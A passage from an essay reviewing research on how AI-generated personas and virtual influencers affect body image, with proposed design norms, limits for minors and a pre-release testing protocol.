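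*The influence of idealised and non-idealised models on the effectiveness of advertisements* (2025) isolates the effect of body size more cleanly because it used the same women in both sets of pictures. The study took existing pictures of five plus-size models from clothing brands' websites and digitally slimmed them, keeping the same face, hair and outfit. In Britain, 235 young women saw the advertisements in a simulated Instagram feed, among pictures of things like animals and beaches. Body appreciation rose among those who saw the plus-size versions and did not change among those who saw the slimmed ones.

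*Self-comparison with influencers but not general Instagram use* (2025) reports that 327 college women were less satisfied with their bodies after seeing fit and thin women and more satisfied after seeing plus-size women. Both reactions were stronger in women who tended to compare themselves with influencers.

*Experimental research on non-idealized models* (De Lenne, Vandenbosch and colleagues, 2023) reviews 86 studies of how these models affect body image, well-being and advertising outcomes. Most of the studies found positive effects or none, and a few found negative effects. De Lenne and colleagues suggest that the results vary partly because researchers use many labels and unclear definitions for a non-idealised body.

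An older objection is that larger models might encourage unhealthy habits. According to Fortune (2015), Lily Lin and Brent McFerran theorised that people who see more of these models have less motivation to eat well and exercise. They were particularly interested in advertisements that call larger bodies "real" or "normal". Their five experiments, with 168 women in total, are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but they are a reason to ask viewers about eating and exercise as well as satisfaction.

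It is unclear whether larger bodies help by widening women's idea of what looks good or by making them feel slimmer in comparison. If the reason is downward comparison, the benefit goes mainly to slim viewers, who gain it by feeling superior to the character. Fardouly and colleagues found that women had more positive impressions of the larger women than of the smaller ones, which suggests they weren't looking down on the larger women. But most participants in these experiments were not large themselves. In Nie's, only about 12% had a body mass index of 25 or more.

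### Would an ordinary-looking AI persona help in the same way?

Designers should expect an ordinary-looking AI persona to do less harm than a perfect one, but not to make viewers feel better. Unattractive avatars did not reassure women the way photographs of unattractive women had. Seeing a larger woman in an advertisement may also be comforting partly because viewers know a company chose to hire her, which is not true of an AI-generated model.

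In the one direct test, which was small, Lin and Bi found that body shape and visible wealth act together. This suggests that designers should avoid giving a persona both a thin body and a luxurious life.

Users also have to ask image generators for ordinary bodies. Researchers in Toronto found that the generators they used drew mostly young, thin women. They advise users to write prompts thoughtfully and consider how they will present the pictures in public, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body*. Dinkar and colleagues found that such prompts can backfire, so someone has to check the pictures.

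### Sexualised framing and attention to looks

A rule against sexualised pictures would probably do little for self-image. In the experiment by Fardouly and colleagues, the amount of sexualisation had little impact, although a comparison with about 97 women on each side could have missed a small effect. There may be other good reasons for the rule, such as how viewers treat real women, but this experiment did not examine them.

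In the same experiment, self-objectification (seeing one's own body as an object) increased in every group, including among women who saw larger bodies without any sexualisation. This raises a problem for body-positive personas, because posts that celebrate a body still make people think about bodies. However, no group saw pictures without people, so the questions about participants' bodies may have been enough to cause the increase.

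Other experiments have had different results. Nelson and colleagues found no significant differences in self-objectification between women who saw body-positive, thin-ideal and neutral posts. Nie found that self-objectification fell after body-positive advertisements, and suggests this was because the captions described what bodies can do and how comfortable the clothes were. If that is right, a persona with an ordinary body should be shown doing things, with captions about the activity.

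### Flaws, and a life not centred on looks

Song, Adnan and Ibrahim (2025), in *The impact of functionality-focused social media images on positive body image*, tested the difference between doing and posing. They showed 420 Chinese students pictures of thin or full-figured women who were either active, for example lifting or stretching, or posing. A fifth group saw scenery. Body appreciation could range from 10 to 50, and the averages below allow for differences between the groups at the start:

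| What the students saw | Body appreciation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Thin women posing | 32.5 |
| Thin women being active | 37.5 |
| Full-figured women posing | 40.7 |
| Full-figured women being active | 40.7 |
| Scenery | 38.9 |

Showing thin women being active seems to have removed most of the harm of seeing them, but students who saw full-figured women did better whether the women were active or posed. The averages are only a rough guide, because the article's statistical tests don't match them. For example, the article reports a strong difference between the effects of active and posed full-figured women on how much students appreciated what their own bodies could do, but the averages were 594 and 592 out of 700.

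Showing people being active can also make viewers less satisfied with their bodies. Song and colleagues describe an experiment by Mulgrew and colleagues in which women who saw average-sized models being active were less satisfied with their bodies than women who saw them posing, perhaps because the activities took a lot of skill. A persona doing handstands on a beach likewise shows viewers a skill many of them lack, and its operator can generate the image without anyone having trained for it.

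Some makers have given characters flaws on purpose. CNN's *This ‘imperfect’ virtual influencer is challenging beauty standards in China* (2021) describes Angie, a Chinese character with a more realistic body and personality than most. Many followers told Angie about their day in group chats, although they knew the character wasn't real, and one called Angie "more realistic than many people who are actually real". This shows that people can be fond of an imperfect character, but not that such a character is better for their self-image.

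Imperfect virtual influencers may be better for brands than perfect ones. Cheng, Toung and Ho compared the two in four studies, reported in *The peril of perfection*, and found that perfect influencers led to more negative opinions of brands because people saw these influencers as a threat to human identity.

Designers who want to reduce comparisons of looks should change the character's appearance first. Giving it a personality flaw probably won't help much if its body stays perfect, since personality made little difference in the earlier experiment with attractive women.

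### A character that is obviously artificial

Popa ran the only direct test of this idea, and it has a serious flaw. Popa took a picture of Dagny, a virtual influencer with blonde hair and blue eyes, and made a less human-like version by moving the eyes apart and turning the skin greyish. Women who saw the altered version compared their looks with Dagny's less (1.99 against 2.29 on a 7-point scale). They were also less dissatisfied with their bodies (55.3 against 60.0 out of 100), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two groups had almost the same self-esteem about their appearance, so any effect on self-esteem came only indirectly, through comparison.

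But the alterations also lowered the character's attractiveness rating from 4.23 to 3.07 out of 5, so the women may have felt better because the character was plainer rather than because it was less human. Popa had checked for this beforehand and found no comparable difference, but the check was small, with about 15 people per picture.

A fair test would compare stylised and realistic characters that viewers find equally attractive, because a beautiful cartoon might do as much harm as a beautiful photograph.

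### Diets, products and "transformations"

Axios found AI-generated figures selling wellness products, but nobody seems to have tested how much harm such figures do when they credit their bodies to a diet or product.

The case against presenting an AI persona's body as the result of a product doesn't depend on an experiment, because the claim is false. A generator drew the "after" picture, so it isn't evidence that a tea or a twelve-week plan works. *Artificial presence, real-life influence* (2025), an experiment on computer-generated characters and health advice, makes the related point that these characters cannot have health issues. They also have no experience of getting better. A rule against such claims might not stop viewers from envying the body, but it would give them one less reason to spend money or skip meals to get it. It would restrict companies very little, since they could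 still show the product.

*What I eat in a day videos* (2025) describes an experiment in which 78 women watched TikTok videos about food that showed no body, a thin body or a muscular one. Researchers could repeat it with an AI-generated body, with and without a claim that the food produced that body. This would test the norm directly and help show how much the body adds to the message.

### Personas in children's feeds

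The case for limits for minors is precautionary, because the experiments on AI personas and body image have left them out. Children may also find it harder to recognise the characters as artificial. Ynetnews' *When perfect AI influencers shape our children's self-image* describes its writer's talks in Israeli schools, where most pupils reportedly get it wrong when asked to pick out the real models. This evidence is anecdotal, but few tests of whether people can tell AI portraits from real ones have included children.

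A platform could limit accounts that are mainly about an artificial character's looks without banning them. For example, it could stop recommending them to users under 16 but still let those users find them by searching. To test the limit, it could stop recommending these accounts to half of a group of volunteers for two months, with their parents' consent, and ask the whole group every week how they feel about their bodies. If the two halves gave similar answers, that would be a reason to drop the limit.

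Any such rule needs a definition of "appearance-focused". A definition based on the share of posts that promote beauty products, clothes or exercise would be crude but easy to check.

### Teaching people to resist the ideal

People will still see idealised characters whatever designers do, so it makes sense to work on how people respond to them too. *School-Based Interventions Improve Body Image and Media Literacy in Youth* (Kurz, Rosendahl and colleagues, 2021) combined 17 evaluations of school programmes, covering 7,392 pupils aged 10 to 15. The programmes improved media literacy and body image, although the results varied a lot.

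Programmes that used cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding clashing beliefs, worked best. Unlike labels, they challenge the thin ideal itself, typically by asking pupils to argue against it, which makes it harder to keep believing in it.

*Digital Interventions for Improving Body Dissatisfaction in Children and Emerging Adults* (2025) combined 20 trials with 5,251 participants, mostly girls and young women. The programmes included websites, apps, videos, games and a chatbot. They lowered body dissatisfaction by 0.38 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.63) and reduced comparison and internalisation by slightly less. The improvement in body dissatisfaction is slightly larger than the harm idealised pictures usually do in experiments, but the programmes last a few weeks at most, and people continue to see idealised pictures afterwards.

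The evidence is also weaker than the number of trials suggests. The reviewers judged 13 of the 20 trials to have a high risk of bias, and only three of the 20 had long-term follow-up. Seven trials used a waiting list as the comparison group, so participants knew whether they were getting help.

Parents can do something similar at home by asking children whether the characters they follow inspire or frustrate them, as the Ynetnews author suggests. This is probably more useful than the author's other tip, to look closely at hands and fingers. When the Axios reporter asked ChatGPT to edit a photo to make the reporter look slimmer, the result had no extra fingers or other obvious signs of editing.

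### A test before release

A company could test a persona on people from its intended audience before it launches, by randomly assigning them to four groups that see:

- the persona as designed
- the same character with a more ordinary face and body, in the same clothes and settings
- a real person of similar age, style and attractiveness
- pictures without people, such as landscapes.

Comparing the idealised persona with landscapes would show whether it does harm. Comparing it with an ordinary version would show how much of the harm comes from its perfection, which the designer can change. Comparing it with a real person would show whether being artificial adds anything. A persona shouldn't be judged safe just because it does no more harm than a fashion model, since pictures of fashion models do harm.

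Each group should see many pictures. Given Popa's experience, far more than 15 people should rate the attractiveness of each set beforehand. Participants would rate their body satisfaction, mood, self-objectification and how much they compared themselves, both before and after seeing the pictures. Questions about other things, such as the brand or holiday plans, would help to hide the study's purpose. For a companion character, the questions should also cover abilities and conduct.

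The company should write down in advance what result would stop the release. Statistically significant harm is a bad criterion, because a company could avoid finding any by testing groups as small as Kaplan's, which had about 31 women each. A better rule would allow release only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a drop in body satisfaction of more than 0.2 standard deviations compared with viewing landscapes.

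With 250 people in each group, and a correlation of 0.8 between their ratings before and after, the interval would extend about 0.1 on either side of the estimate. A persona with the usual effect of idealised pictures, a drop of 0.31, would fail because its interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.4. A harmless persona would pass about 96% of the time, and one that did a third of the usual harm would pass about half the time. With 31 people per group, the interval would extend about 0.3 on either side, so a persona could pass only if viewers seemed to feel better after seeing it. The limit of 0.2 is a matter of judgement, and a persona for teenagers should have a stricter one.

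An average can hide serious harm to a minority of people, such as women who feel far from their ideal body. A company should therefore recruit enough people who are already unhappy with their looks that it can apply the rule to them separately, and it should offer them support afterwards.

A second stage could last four weeks, with half of the participants following the persona's account and half following an account without people. All would answer a few questions every week and again a month after the stage ends. Nie describes a 28-day experiment with young Italian women in which daily body-positive posts improved mood and body image compared with idealised ones, so a study of this length is practical. With a few hundred people, the study would probably miss a very small effect but could detect a drop that grows from week to week, which should also stop the release.

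Chaudhry and colleagues advise companies to follow how audiences talk about identity, bodies and well-being after the launch, as well as how much they engage. They also advise caution about using artificial characters in content on body image or mental health.

The people responsible for sales shouldn't decide alone how to present an AI persona, because Popa's more harmful character also made women keener to buy (3.88 against 3.21 on a 7-point scale).

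### What would these norms cost?

That result suggests that less perfect characters may sell less, but most of the other evidence is more encouraging. In the experiment with slimmed models, women had a better opinion of the brands that showed plus-size models and remembered more of their names and products without prompting. Only the slimmed pictures had been edited, though, so traces of editing may have put some women off. Realism may not be necessary either. MediaCat's *Influencer study* describes an experiment in which cartoonish or stylised virtual influencers performed as well as real people.

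*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a large field experiment in which AI disclosure reduced engagement with highly realistic virtual influencers, apparently because it violated people's expectations. Among people who had dealt with virtual influencers before, however, realistic ones with a disclosure got more engagement than less human-like ones. This reduction may therefore shrink as people get used to these characters.

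A more serious problem is that companies can appear diverse by generating larger or darker-skinned models instead of hiring them. Levi's faced a backlash when it announced plans to use AI-generated models to make its pictures more diverse. That led Xie, Muralidharan and Phua at Southern Methodist University to run three studies with more than 700 American women aged 18 to 54, using advertisements in which a made-up fashion brand promoted body positivity with AI-generated plus-size models.

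When the advertisements disclosed that the models were AI-generated, women liked the brand less and were less willing to buy from it or recommend it. The researchers attributed this to perceived hypocrisy, because the brand was celebrating real bodies without showing any. A plain "AI-generated" label did not reverse the effect, but adding a sentence explaining that the AI system had learned only from licensed photos of real people with diverse bodies raised opinions to the level of brands that used no AI. Concrete details also helped, such as stating that the clothes came in sizes XXS to 6XL.

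But a woman can trust a brand more without feeling any better about her body. Customers also can't check whether the extra sentence is true, and it doesn't give larger models any work.

The backlash may be worse when AI-generated models belong to groups that advertising has neglected. The Advertising Research Foundation summarises experiments in which disclosing that Black models were AI-generated lowered opinions of the brand by making it seem less authentic and committed to diversity. Disclosure had no similar effect for white models. *Inauthentic inclusion* (Sands, Demsar and colleagues, 2024) also argues that a brand's plan to use AI-generated diverse models can backfire. Brands can most simply avoid this by hiring diverse people and using AI-generated models, if at all, alongside them.

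The last objection is paternalism. Many adults enjoy glamorous characters, and some followers say these characters motivate them. A norm about bodies would also require someone to decide which bodies are ordinary, and could imply that naturally thin people are a problem. Zoë Bisbing, a therapist in New York, told Axios that "it's not hard to find size diversity" online, and suggested searching for terms such as "body acceptance". Adults who dislike what they see can do that, but people who feel worst about their bodies may be the least likely to.

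These are good reasons to keep the norms on bodies voluntary for adult audiences. They are weaker for children, who have less control over what they see, and they don't apply to false claims about diets. Leaving a persona's body unspecified isn't neutral either, because the image generator will probably make it young and thin.
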